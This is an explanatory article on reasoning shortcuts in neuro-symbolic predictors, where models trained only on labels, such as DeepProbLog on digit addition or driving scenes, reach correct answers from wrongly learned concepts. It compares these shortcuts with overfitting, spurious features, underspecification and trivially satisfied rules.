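# Reasoning shortcuts in neuro-symbolic learning: correct labels from wrongly learned concepts

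## How a neuro-symbolic predictor learns concepts from labels

Neuro-symbolic artificial intelligence combines neural networks, which learn from examples, with symbolic reasoning, which derives conclusions from explicit rules. Neuro-symbolic predictors are a family of such systems for classification tasks whose answers must follow rules that people wrote in advance, such as traffic laws or arithmetic. A neural network turns a raw input, such as a photograph, into named properties, and the rules turn those properties into an answer. Developers usually train the whole system on inputs and correct answers, with no information about the properties. The model can then reach correct answers using properties that do not match their names, a failure that researchers call a reasoning shortcut.

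### Concepts, rules and two tasks

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026) defines a neuro-symbolic task by four things. The input x is usually an image, and the label y is the answer the model has to give. The concepts c are discrete, nameable properties of the input, such as "this digit is 4" or "a pedestrian is present". The prior knowledge K is the set of logical rules that relate concepts to labels. The designers supply K before training, and most of the theory assumes that it is correct.

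The rules are defined over concepts such as pedestrians and digits, but the model's input consists of pixels. Nobody can write down by hand which pixel patterns make up a pedestrian, so a neural network has to learn to recognize the concepts. This network, the concept extractor f, maps an input to a probability distribution over concept values. The inference layer, β, then applies the prior knowledge to the concepts to derive the label.

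*DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) introduced the standard toy task, MNIST-Add, along with the neuro-symbolic programming language the paper is named after. The input is a pair of images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and the label is the sum of the two digits. For example, an image of a 3 and an image of a 5 have the label 8. The two digits are the concepts, and K is the single rule y = c₁ + c₂. There are 100 possible digit pairs but only 19 possible sums. No training example labels the individual digits.

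A more realistic task comes from driving. *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2020) introduced BDD-OIA, a dataset of 22,924 five-second dashcam clips of crowded streets, each with at least five pedestrians or cyclists and more than five vehicles. Crowdworkers marked which of four actions were possible in each clip (move forward, stop or slow down, turn left, turn right) and which of 21 explanations applied, such as a green traffic light or a solid line on the left. Neuro-symbolic researchers treat the explanations as binary concepts and add rules that connect them to the actions. In the version that *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) describes, the training set has about 16,000 frames, and the rule for turning left combines reasons for the turn, such as a left-turn lane, with obstacles to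 it, such as a solid line.

A much smaller version is enough to explain the theory. It has three binary concepts (green light, red light, pedestrian) and one rule, which is that the car must stop if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light. The rule does not depend on the green light.

### One forward pass

Suppose the extractor assigns a dashcam image a probability of 0.9 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian. DeepProbLog treats the concepts as independent given the input, so the probability of a combination is the product of the separate probabilities. The action is the same whether or not there is a green light, so only the four combinations of red light and pedestrian matter.

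| Red light | Pedestrian | Probability | Action under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | go |
| no | yes | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | stop |
| yes | no | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | stop |
| yes | yes | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | stop |

The inference layer adds up the rows that lead to the same action. "Stop" gets 0.02 + 0.72 + 0.18 = 0.92 and "go" gets 0.08, so the model predicts "stop". In general form the calculation is

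p(y | x; K) = Σ_c p(y | c; K) · p(c | x).

The sum runs over all concept combinations c. The factor p(c | x) comes from the extractor. The factor p(y | c; K) comes from the inference layer and contains nothing to learn: in both tasks it is 1 if the rules give label y for the combination c, and 0 if they do not. (Where rules leave several labels open for one combination, DeepProbLog spreads the probability evenly over them.)

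The digit task works in the same way. *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019), a longer account of the system, has an example with an image of a 0, an image of a 1, and the question how probable it is that they sum to 1. For the image of the 0, the extractor gives probability 0.8 to the digit 0 and 0.1 to the digit 1. For the image of the 1, it gives 0.2 to the digit 0 and 0.6 to the digit 1. The remaining probability sits on the digits 2 to 9, which cannot be part of a sum of 1. Only two combinations are left:

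- 0 followed by 1, with probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48
- 1 followed by 0, with probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02

Their total, 0.50, is the model's probability for the label 1.

Listing combinations one by one soon becomes impractical. The 21 binary concepts of the full driving task have 2²¹ combinations, about two million, and each additional concept doubles the number. DeepProbLog avoids the full list by compiling the rules into a circuit of additions and multiplications that reuses shared parts of the sum. The problem is still intractable in the worst case, which is one reason other designs exist.

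### Training on labels alone

Training adjusts the extractor so that the correct labels become as probable as possible. Formally, it maximises the average log-likelihood of the training set D,

L = (1/|D|) Σ_(x,y)∈D log p(y | x; K).

Since the forward pass consists of sums and products, backpropagation can carry the gradient of this quantity through the rules and into the network. Training updates the network's weights and leaves the rules fixed.

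Suppose the correct label for the digit pair is 1. The combination "0 followed by 1" supplies 0.48 of the total probability of 0.50, or 96 per cent, and "1 followed by 0" supplies the other 4 per cent. If the extractor ends in a softmax, the usual output function for classifiers, the gradient for each digit is its share of that total minus its current probability. For the image of the 0, the digit 0 has a share of 0.96 and a probability of 0.8, so its score rises. The digit 1 has a share of 0.04 and a probability of 0.1, so its score falls, as do the scores of the digits 2 to 9, whose share is zero. The update therefore strengthens whichever admissible combination was already most probable. If the starting values had favoured "1 followed by 0", the same label would have strengthened that combination instead. A single network processes both images, so the update to its weights adds the contributions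 from both.

Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues (2023) proved in *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* that the likelihood is maximal exactly when, for every training example, the extractor puts all its probability on concept combinations that are consistent with the correct label under the rules. How it divides the probability among those combinations does not affect the likelihood.

Training on input-label pairs without concept annotations is called label supervision. The concepts are latent variables, which the model uses to compute its answer but whose values never appear in the data. In concept supervision, some or all examples also include the true concept values, and an additional loss term penalises the extractor for getting them wrong. These values take a lot of work to collect. A driving log might supply the driver's action, but somebody has to look at each scene to record the lights,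 lanes and pedestrians. BDD-OIA has concept annotations only because crowdworkers went through 21 explanations for every clip, and the rarest of these, the absence of a lane on the left, still occurs just 150 times.

Label supervision also works well by the usual measure. The 2019 experiments compared DeepProbLog with a conventional convolutional network that classified the two images directly into one of the 19 sums. The figures are test-set accuracies on the sums.

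| Training pairs | Conventional network | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 93.5% | 97.2% |
| 3,000 | 78.3% | 92.2% |
| 300 | 23.6% | 67.2% |

The smallest setting was unstable, with a spread of 25 percentage points around DeepProbLog's average, but the trend is clear enough. DeepProbLog is given the rules of addition and only has to tell ten digits apart, whereas the conventional network has to learn the sums of 100 digit pairs.

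### Three other ways of using the rules

Probabilistic predictors place a probabilistic inference layer on top of the extractor, and DeepProbLog is the best-known example. Three other designs appear often in research on reasoning shortcuts.

**Semantic Loss.** In *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017) turned the rules into a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that a network's outputs satisfy them. They multiplied this penalty by a weight and added it to an existing loss. In a neuro-symbolic predictor that uses this method, the network outputs both concepts and labels, and the penalty pushes the two towards agreement. After training, the network predicts the label without using the rules.

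*Logic Tensor Networks* (Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2020) replaces true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1, and "and", "or" and "there exists" with arithmetic operations. The loss is one minus the degree to which the rules hold. For the digit pair above, the two allowed combinations have truth values 0.48 and 0.02. The paper's early-training setting averages these to 0.25, whereas the probabilistic predictor adds them to get 0.50. At test time, the model takes the most probable concepts and picks the label that best satisfies the rules.

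**Abductive Learning.** Inspired by the decipherment of Mayan numerals, Dai, Xu and colleagues (2018) worked backwards from the label in *Tunneling Neural Perception and Logic Reasoning through Abductive Learning*. If the network classifies two images as 4 and 4 but the label is 9, a reasoning module lists the digit pairs that add up to 9 and selects one close to the network's output, such as 4 and 5. *Curriculum Abductive Learning* (2025) calls these two steps abduction and selection. The network then trains on the revised digits as if they were the true ones, so the reasoning step doesn't have to be differentiable.

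All four designs follow ordinary logic when the extractor is certain of the concepts. If it puts all its probability on the digits 2 and 3, each design predicts the label 5. The Semantic Loss is a partial exception, because its label comes from the network and agrees with the rules only to the extent that training has driven the penalty to zero.

When the extractor is uncertain, the designs compute different losses, so they learn along different paths. Logic Tensor Networks and Abductive Learning avoid the sum over all combinations, which can make them faster, but they get stuck in poor local optima more easily. Badreddine and colleagues found that about one run in five on digit addition stayed in one from the start. With fuzzy logic, two logically equivalent ways of writing a rule can also give different losses. Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues proved an optimality condition that applies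 to both the probabilistic predictor and the Semantic Loss, so at the optimum both place the same requirement on the extractor.

### What users expect of such models

Users expect a neuro-symbolic predictor to label complicated inputs accurately, as with any deep network, and to produce labels that obey the rules. A probabilistic inference layer guarantees that the labels obey the rules, because it assigns zero probability to any label that contradicts them, whatever the image shows. The Semantic Loss does not guarantee this on new inputs. The difference matters in practice for a car that must not drive through a red light, and *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) uses DeepProbLog in its BDD-OIA experiments for this reason.

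An extractor that recognises digits should also be reusable wherever digits occur. In one of the 2019 DeepProbLog experiments, researchers took a digit network trained only on sums of single digits and used it, without further training, in a program that adds two-digit numbers. It reached 93.4 per cent accuracy, against 95.2 per cent for a network trained on two-digit sums, a difference that was not statistically significant. Engineers would like to reuse driving concepts in the same way, by moving a pedestrian detector to a vehicle with different rules, or using it to verify formally that a car always stops for people on the road.

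Finally, users expect explanations they can read. If a model stops the car, the explanation can be that the red-light concept was active, and a person can compare that with the scene.

Accuracy and compliance concern the label, so a test set with labels is enough to measure them. Reuse and explanation depend on whether the concept named "pedestrian" responds to pedestrians, which such a test set does not measure. According to Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, researchers in the field had generally believed that the prior knowledge constrains the learned concepts to behave as intended.

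## What a reasoning shortcut is

Suppose a training set for digit addition contains only two pairs of images. One pair shows a 2 and a 3 and has the label 5. The other shows a 4 and a 5 and has the label 9. A single network reads each image separately. It fits both labels if it reads all four digits correctly, but it also fits them with these readings:

| Digit in the image | Network's reading |
|---|---|
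| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 6 |

The inference layer adds 4 and 1 to get 5, and 3 and 6 to get 9. If the network is certain of these readings, each correct label has probability 1 and the log-likelihood is log 1 = 0, its highest possible value. The gradient is also zero, because each chosen digit has a share of 1 and a probability of 1, so further training doesn't change the readings.

Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues use this example in their 2026 survey to show that a shortcut does not require bad data or bad rules. Both labels are correct, and so is the rule of addition. More images of the same two pairs would not help, because the wrong readings fit them too, but a new pair might. For example, two fives labeled 10 would exclude these readings, which take each five for a 6 and so give 12.

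Training sets with more sums can have the same problem. Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues give an example with four: 0 + 6 = 6, 2 + 8 = 10, 4 + 6 = 10 and 4 + 8 = 12. A network that reads 0 as 5, 2 as 7, 4 as 9, 6 as 1 and 8 as 3 gets all four sums right, although it reads every even digit as an odd one.

### The definition

To define when a reading is wrong, the survey first describes how the data are generated. Each input x has true concept values g, such as (2, 3). A true extractor f* maps the input to these values, and a true inference layer β* maps the values to the label. Three assumptions simplify the theory: the label depends on the input only through the concepts, each input has exactly one combination of concept values, and each combination has exactly one label.

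Because the prior knowledge is correct, the model's inference layer β gives the same label as β* whenever it receives one definite combination of concepts. Therefore, only the learned extractor f can be wrong.

A theorem in the survey puts the optimality condition for label supervision into this notation. The model reaches the maximum likelihood exactly when

(β ∘ f)(x) = (β* ∘ f*)(x)

for every input x that occurs in the data, apart from a set of inputs with probability zero. The notation β ∘ f means "first f, then β". The theorem follows from a standard fact about likelihood. Averaged over the data, the log-likelihood equals a constant minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the predicted label distribution is from the true one. This divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal.

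Both sides of the equation are distributions over labels, and the extractor appears only together with the inference layer, so f does not have to equal f*. For the images of a 2 and a 3, f* outputs (2, 3), which β* turns into 5. An extractor that outputs (4, 1) also satisfies the equation, because 4 + 1 is 5. This can happen whenever the rules give two different combinations of concepts the same label and the network is flexible enough to learn the wrong one.

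The survey defines a shortcut predictor as a model that reaches the maximum likelihood although f differs from f* on the data. The maximum-likelihood requirement goes back to the 2023 analysis by Marconato, Vergari and colleagues. Better training or more examples can in principle correct an extractor that makes errors on both the concepts and the labels. The definition covers the extractors for which these measures are not enough, because their likelihood is already at its maximum. In practice, trained networks only come close to the maximum, so researchers also use a graded measure, the shortcut risk, which compares the error on the concepts with the error on the labels.

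### Concept remapping

An extractor is a complicated function of pixels, and most of its details do not matter here. What matters is which concepts it reports for which true concepts. The concept remapping α records this. For each true combination g, it averages the extractor's output over all images that show g:

α(g) = E_(x∼p*(x|g)) [f(x)].

For the true extractor, α is the identity function, id, which maps every combination to itself. For the shortcut with two sums, α(2, 3) = (4, 1) and α(4, 5) = (3, 6). When α maps each combination to a single combination, as it does here, we can write it as a table. The table for digit addition has 100 rows. It is far easier to study than a neural network and lets us count the task's shortcuts.

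The survey restates the definition in these terms. A remapping α is a reasoning shortcut for an inference layer β if it meets three conditions:

- α is not the identity.
- The network can learn some extractor that produces α.
- β(α(g)) = β*(g) for every combination g in the support, that is, every combination that occurs in the training data.

The condition about learnable extractors makes the definition depend on the architecture. A network that receives both images together could output the digits in reverse order, as (3, 2) instead of (2, 3), and all sums would still be correct. A network that receives one image at a time cannot do this, because it has no information about whether the image is on the left or right.

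In 2023, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues defined the shortcut as the extractor itself, a concept distribution that maximises the likelihood of the training set but does not match the true one. In the survey, the shortcut is the remapping, so two networks with entirely different weights can have the same shortcut.

The change also affects combinations that never occur in training. Under the survey's definition, the labels only have to be right on the support, but α is a shortcut unless it equals the identity everywhere. So if an extractor gets every combination in the training data right but gets some other combination wrong, its remapping counts as a shortcut. The 2023 definition did not treat this as a separate case, and Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues interpret that definition as assuming data with unlimited support. If the training data contain every combination, this difference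 disappears, and all shortcuts come from shortcut predictors.

Other researchers have reached similar definitions from logic. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, treat the rules as constraints on a mapping from network outputs to concept names. A shortcut is any mapping, other than the intended one, that satisfies all the constraints. In their simplest example, four outputs stand for the digits 0 to 3, and the only constraints are that the outputs for 0 and 3 add up to 3 and that the outputs for 1 and 2 do too. Swapping 1 and 2 satisfies both constraints, so it is a shortcut. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) defines a shortcut in terms of logic programs, as an interpretation that satisfies all the rules but is not the one the programmer intended.

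### Swaps, collapses, mixtures and unseen combinations

Shortcuts can behave quite differently from one another, as the small driving task shows. In this task, the car must stop if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light. The table leaves out the green light.

| True scene | Reported after a swap | Reported after a collapse | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | neither | neither | go |
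| red light only | pedestrian only | red light only | stop |
| pedestrian only | red light only | red light only | stop |
| both | both | red light only | stop |

In a swap, the model consistently exchanges two concepts. It still makes a different prediction for each scene, but two of the predictions are wrong. In a collapse, the model makes the same prediction for several different scenes. Here it predicts a red light and nothing else whenever there is a reason to stop. Both remappings give the correct action in every row, but neither is the identity, so both are shortcuts even if the training data contain all four scenes.

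The example with two sums also allows a collapse. A network that reads 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 5 and 5 as 4 gets both sums right, since 4 + 1 = 5 and 5 + 4 = 9, but it cannot tell a 2 from a 5. Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues describe a similar case in which a model has to decide whether two objects have the same colour. In the first task the objects are grey or red, and in the next they are green or blue. The model can answer every question in both tasks with only two colour concepts, for example one for grey and green and another for red and blue. It then fails when a grey object appears next to a green one.

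Takemura and colleagues mostly limit their analysis to one-to-one mappings, which excludes collapses. They regard one-to-one shortcuts as the harder case because each output still stands for exactly one concept, as in the intended mapping.

A shortcut can also be a probabilistic mixture. In the survey's driving example, whenever there is a reason to stop, the model assigns probability 0.5 each to "pedestrian only" and "red light only". Both imply "stop", so the correct action has probability 1. The mixture is a shortcut because the likelihood is maximal but the remapping is not the identity. This is true even though half the probability is on the correct concepts when the scene contains only a pedestrian.

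Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, showed that every optimum of DeepProbLog's likelihood is a mixture of deterministic optima, which map each true combination to exactly one reported combination. Their result covers tasks where the concepts determine the label. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues found that when the rules allow several labels for one combination, there may be optima that are not such mixtures.

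The same mixture can come from very different extractors. One might split its probability evenly between a pedestrian and a red light for every image. Another might assign probability 1 to a pedestrian by day and to a red light by night. If half of the images of each scene are taken at night, both extractors have the same average output and therefore the same α. DeepProbLog can learn the second extractor but not the first, because it treats the concepts as independent. If a pedestrian and a red light each have a probability of 0.5, the probability that there is neither is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. "Stop" then has a probability of only 0.75, which is not optimal.

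A deterministic shortcut is a shortcut for every inference layer that follows the rules, but a mixture can be a shortcut for some inference layers and not others.

Suppose, finally, that the training data never show a red light and a pedestrian together. An extractor could read the other three scenes correctly and report "neither" when both are present. It is not a shortcut predictor, since it equals f* on all the data, but its remapping is still a reasoning shortcut under the survey's definition. The rules distinguish the two scenes, giving "stop" for the true one and "go" for the reported one, so the label is wrong too. Testing on scenes with both a pedestrian and a red light would therefore reveal this error from the labels alone, but would not reveal the swap. The survey's definition thus covers both errors caused by rules that allow several readings and errors caused by networks that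 fail to generalise to new combinations.

### Are the names arbitrary?

Every version of the definition compares the learned concepts with true or intended ones, but training uses only images, labels and rules. In the rules, "red light" is only a symbol, and the stopping rule treats it the same way as the symbol "pedestrian". One could therefore object that swapping the two concepts is not an error, because the network still has one output that responds to pedestrians and another that responds to red lights, and only the designers' names for them are mismatched. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, an article on how symbols get their meaning, describes a name as a "usually arbitrary" response to a class of inputs.

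But the names have a use outside the training task, because designers write rules in words that other rules and other people also use. In their theory, Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues let the rules and the data change from one task to the next but assume that the meaning of each concept stays the same. For example, whether an image shows a dog depends on the image, not on how the current rules use the concept. The stopping rule alone does not determine which output should be called "red light", but traffic law as a whole treats red lights and pedestrians differently.

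Marconato, Vergari and colleagues illustrate this with an autonomous ambulance that reuses the car's extractor. A new rule allows the ambulance to pass a red light in an emergency if there are no pedestrians on the road. Suppose the extractor has swapped the two concepts, and a pedestrian is crossing where there is no red light. The extractor outputs a red light and no pedestrian. Under the old rule, the vehicle correctly stops. Under the new rule, in an emergency, the inference layer lets the ambulance go, and it drives at the pedestrian. On an empty road with a red light, the extractor would output a pedestrian and the ambulance would wait. The inference is valid in both cases, but it starts from the wrong concepts.

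A new rule exposes the swap only if it treats the two concepts differently. The survey also considers a car that must learn to stop at stop signs. Since red lights, pedestrians and stop signs all lead to "stop", the extractor may equate stop signs with red lights without losing accuracy. Explanations can expose a swap without a new rule, but only if somebody checks them against the scene and sees, for example, that the swapped model stopped for a pedestrian but gave a red light as its reason.

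The objection is partly right. The swap does no harm if the model is used only with its training rules and on data similar to its training data, and nobody relies on its explanations. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues agree that a predictor with shortcuts can still be usable when the only goal is accurate labels that follow the rules.

### What renaming can repair

The objection is also right that a wrong name is easy to correct. After training, somebody can annotate the concepts in a few images, compare the annotations with the model's predicted concepts and rename the outputs. For the first shortcut with two sums, one annotated image of each digit is enough, provided the network classifies each digit consistently. The renaming changes 4 to 2, 1 to 3, 3 to 4 and 6 to 5. The inference layer then adds the true digits, and the sums are still correct.

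Renaming concepts cannot fix a collapse. If the network classifies both 2 and 5 as 4, no new name for 4 is correct for both digits. The output does not distinguish them, so the extractor has to be retrained.

Some one-to-one remappings do more than rename concepts. Suppose the driving model predicts "both" when there is only a red light, "red light only" when there are both, and the other two scenes correctly. No two scenes produce the same prediction, and the action is always right. But the output called "pedestrian" now responds to either a pedestrian or a red light but not both, a condition that no single word from the traffic rules describes. A user could still recover the true scene with a lookup table of whole combinations, but for the full driving task that table would have about two million rows.

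The survey's condition for renaming is that the learned concepts match the true ones up to their order and a separate one-to-one change in each concept's values. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues think such a match is unlikely by chance, and report that trained models are often prone to collapse. Checking the condition also requires concept annotations, which label supervision was supposed to make unnecessary.

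### Discriminating and identifying

Harnad's article is about how the symbols in a formal system can have meaning of their own, not just the meaning people read into them. He compares the problem to learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every entry leads only to more unknown symbols. Prior knowledge is like such a dictionary, because it connects "pedestrian" with "stop" but doesn't describe what a pedestrian looks like. Harnad proposed that a neural network could connect the symbols to the world, which is also its role in neuro-symbolic predictors.

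He distinguished discriminating from identifying. Discriminating means judging whether two inputs are the same and, if not, how much they differ. Identifying means giving the members of a category a common response, such as calling every horse a horse and not a mule. A person can tell things apart without knowing what they are. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues apply this distinction to shortcuts, where the model discriminates well enough for its task but does not fully identify the concepts.

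Their reading is stricter than Harnad's text. If names can be arbitrary, an output that responds to all pedestrians and nothing else has identified pedestrians, even if it is named "red light". The name becomes a problem when rules and descriptions combine it with other names. Harnad's test for meaning covers this, because it also requires a system to be able to describe the things its symbols refer to. A car that reports a red light when a pedestrian crosses fails that requirement. If the concepts collapse, the car fails earlier, because the reported concepts no longer discriminate between a pedestrian and a red light.

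Philosophers dispute whether Harnad's proposal explains meaning. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) argues that the proposal does not solve the problem it was designed for, and Harnad wrote that passing his test would not guarantee that a model had captured subjective meaning. The study of reasoning shortcuts depends on the more modest question of whether a concept responds to the right things.

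Harnad suggested that the network would learn its categories from examples paired with feedback that gives their names. In neuro-symbolic terms, this is concept supervision, whereas label supervision gives feedback only on what follows from the names. In Harnad's own example, a system that has learned "horse" and "stripes" can recognise its first zebra from the description "horse and stripes". If the only feedback is whether an image shows a zebra, the description does not determine which symbol stands for the horse and which for the stripes, because swapping the two symbols does not change the result of "and".

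## How reasoning shortcuts differ from overfitting and other failures

A neuro-symbolic predictor can learn wrong concepts for several reasons, and each needs a different fix. More data usually helps against overfitting, and a restart may help when training gets stuck. Neither helps with the driving model that swaps pedestrians and red lights. The table compares the failures using the same five questions. "New labels" means the labels of fresh examples from the same source as the training data.

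| Failure | Training labels right? | New labels right? | Does more of the same data cure it? | Are the rules or labels wrong? | What reveals it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | yes | no | usually | no | held-out labels |
| Spurious input features | yes | yes | no | no | labels from changed conditions |
| Poor local optimum | no | no | not reliably | no | the training loss |
| Trivial satisfaction of a rule | yes, where there are labels | no | no | no, but the rule is easy to satisfy | labels for the cases the rule should teach |
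| Underspecification | yes | yes | no | no | comparing several trained models under new conditions |
| Multi-hop shortcut | mostly | mostly | no | no | texts that remove the easy clue |
| Reasoning shortcut | yes | yes | no | no, but the rules allow several readings | concept annotations or a new rule |

### Overfitting and poor local optima

An overfitted model has learned details of its training examples that do not carry over to others. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a model as overfitted if it gives the right output on the training images but not on a randomly chosen held-out set. A concept extractor for driving could overfit by memorising, for each training frame, some combination of concepts that leads to the correct action. This would maximise its training likelihood even if the concepts were nonsense, but many of its actions on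 new frames would be wrong too.

More data helps because each new frame may expose the error. Suppose an extractor leads to the wrong action on 1 per cent of frames. The probability that it fits 1,000 randomly chosen frames is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. The swapped extractor never leads to the wrong action, so it fits any number of frames.

Read literally, the 2023 definition of a reasoning shortcut does not exclude overfitting, since a model can reach the maximum likelihood on its training set by memorising it. But Marconato, Vergari and colleagues meant to exclude overfitting, and their counting results assume access to the true risk, the average loss over everything the data source could produce. The 2026 survey avoids the problem by defining the maximum likelihood over unlimited data.

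A poor local optimum is a state in which training stops improving although a better solution exists elsewhere. Suppose half of all frames require a stop and the network is stuck giving every frame the same concept probabilities. It can then do no better than give "stop" a probability of 0.5 each time, for an average loss of −log 0.5, about 0.69, when 0 is possible. The training loss is enough to detect the problem, without a held-out set. Different starting weights may solve it, but more frames may not, because the network has not even fitted the ones it has. Even if its concepts are wrong, this model does not have a reasoning shortcut, because its likelihood is not maximal.

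A reasoning shortcut can be hard to distinguish from poor training by looking only at the concepts. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues trained models on a version of digit addition with only 16 of the 100 digit pairs, eight made of even digits and eight of odd ones. They measured F1, a score that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100. The Semantic Loss scored 99.3 on the sums and 0.2 on the digits, which fits a reasoning shortcut. DeepProbLog scored 0.1 on the digits but only 85.1 on the sums, so it had not reached the best possible labels. Adding a loss term that encourages the model to use all concept values equally raised DeepProbLog's score on the sums to 98.1, but its score on the digits stayed at 0.1, so the shortcut remained.

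### Unlimited, perfect data

Suppose the driving data has no ordinary defects. It contains unlimited frames of all four combinations of pedestrian and red light, with no labelling errors. The stopping rule is correct and complete.

The swapped extractor still leads to the correct action in all four scenes. If it is certain of its concepts, every frame adds log 1 = 0 to its log-likelihood, as for the true extractor, so the two totals stay equal after any number of frames. The data therefore leave the Bayesian odds between the two extractors unchanged.

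Each idealisation rules out another explanation for the wrongly learned concepts. Unlimited frames exclude overfitting, perfect labels exclude noise, full coverage excludes a biased sample, and a correct rule excludes a mistake by the designers. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues conclude that nothing in training favours the correct mapping over the faulty one. The remaining cause is a rule that gives different scenes the same action, combined with a network flexible enough to swap them.

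Full coverage does exclude some wrong extractors. The survey gives the example of one that recognises red lights but never reports a pedestrian. It leads to the correct action on an empty road and at any red light, with or without a pedestrian, but wrongly leads to "go" when a pedestrian is there without a red light. Complete data therefore exclude every mapping that produces a wrong action in some case, but they don't exclude the swap, because it always produces the correct action.

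Marconato, Vergari and colleagues tested this with exhaustive data. In one task, the label was the parity of three binary concepts, meaning whether the number of ones was odd or even. Each of the two labels fits four of the eight possible combinations, so the labels don't identify the combination even when the data includes all eight. The other task was digit addition with all 100 pairs. For each of three designs, they trained models until 30 had reached a label likelihood of at least 0.95, which excluded the runs that had got stuck.

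| Share of these models with a reasoning shortcut | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of three bits | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Digit addition | 96.7% | 82.9% | 100% |

The parity result is especially informative because the network received the true bits as input and only had to copy them. In both tasks, the extractor processed all the concepts of an example together. When it processed each concept separately instead, the share fell to zero in every case. A network can therefore learn wrong concepts even from exhaustive data, but this is not inevitable.

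### Spurious input features

In wider machine learning, "shortcut" usually means a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails when conditions change, a definition that comes from Geirhos and colleagues. In their simplest experiment, a small network learned to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing when the shapes were in other positions, because it had learned the positions and not the shapes.

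Every label in this experiment was correct. The problem was the sampling, which linked position to shape. More images of the same kind would have had the same link, and Geirhos and colleagues point out that very large real datasets contain such links too. For example, cows mostly stand on grass, so a network can learn to recognise cows by the grass and then miss a cow on a beach.

Reasoning shortcuts also pass held-out tests and persist with more data of the same kind, but a labelled test set from changed conditions may not reveal them. Such a test is enough to expose the star network's failure, because the network predicts the wrong label as soon as a star moves. The swapped driving model can still lead to the correct action at night or in another city, as long as its concepts keep responding to the same things and the rule stays the same.

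Reasoning shortcuts and spurious features also have different causes. A spurious feature depends on a correlation in the data, but in the unlimited dataset above, the swap would still be optimal even if pedestrians and red lights were statistically independent. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* attributes wrong concept mappings to "biased or confounded data". This explanation fits many examples, but the parity experiment shows that it is too narrow.

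A neuro-symbolic predictor can also rely on spurious features. Suppose that in the training city every zebra crossing has a pedestrian on it and there are no pedestrians elsewhere. An extractor could then report a pedestrian whenever it detects the stripes. Its concepts would match the true ones in every frame from these streets, so it would not be a shortcut predictor, and concept annotations from the same streets would reveal no error. The error would appear at the first empty crossing, where the car would stop even though no pedestrian was there. In contrast, annotations from the training streets expose the swapped extractor, while new streets may not.

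### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data. They compare this to a system of equations with more unknowns than independent equations. Details such as the random starting weights can determine which model the procedure returns.

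They contrast underspecification with what they call structural failure, where the intended model would score worse than the unintended one. Their example is a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks surgeons drew around suspicious spots. The marks reflected the surgeons' judgment, which may have used information missing from the photograph. A network that ignored the ink would therefore have been less accurate on the held-out set. In an underspecified problem, a good model scores just as well as a bad one, but nothing in training favors it.

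Reasoning shortcuts are a case of underspecification, because the true concept extractor and the shortcuts both reach the maximum likelihood. In theory, a model can therefore learn the correct concepts without losing label accuracy.

D'Amour and colleagues looked for underspecification by training models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed. They compared the models on stress tests, which use inputs chosen to check behaviour that an ordinary held-out set does not cover. The models' results should vary if the problem is underspecification, whereas a structural problem should produce the same defects in all of them. The same comparison can help detect reasoning shortcuts, since one training run might swap two concepts and another might not. Agreement between runs would be only weak evidence against a shortcut, because they might all have learned the same one.

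Reasoning shortcuts are an unusual case of underspecification in two ways. First, the stress tests measure a model's outputs, but the swapped driving model and the correct one choose the same action in every scene. A stress test that distinguishes them has to examine the concepts or use a different rule. Second, D'Amour and colleagues link underspecification to a lack of positivity, the requirement in causal inference that all relevant combinations of conditions can occur in the data. All combinations do occur in the unlimited driving dataset, and the only missing information is which one each frame contains.

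### Rules satisfied trivially

A rule of the form "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false. A network trained to satisfy it can therefore learn to predict that P is false for every input, without learning anything about Q. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*, call this shortcut satisfaction.

An experiment with handwritten digits demonstrated this. It removed the labels from all images of a 6 and used a rule instead: if the network classifies an image as a 9 after a half-turn, it should classify the upright image as a 6. Existing methods tended to satisfy the rule by discouraging the answer 9 for all rotated images, including those of real sixes. The rule's condition was then never met, so the rule gave the network no reason to classify any image as a 6.

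Such a network can fit all its labels, because none of them is a 6. An ordinary test set with all ten digits reveals the failure, since the digit class is the output being tested. More unlabelled sixes would not help, because the rule, though sensible, is too easy to satisfy, and the network can satisfy it in the same way on each of them.

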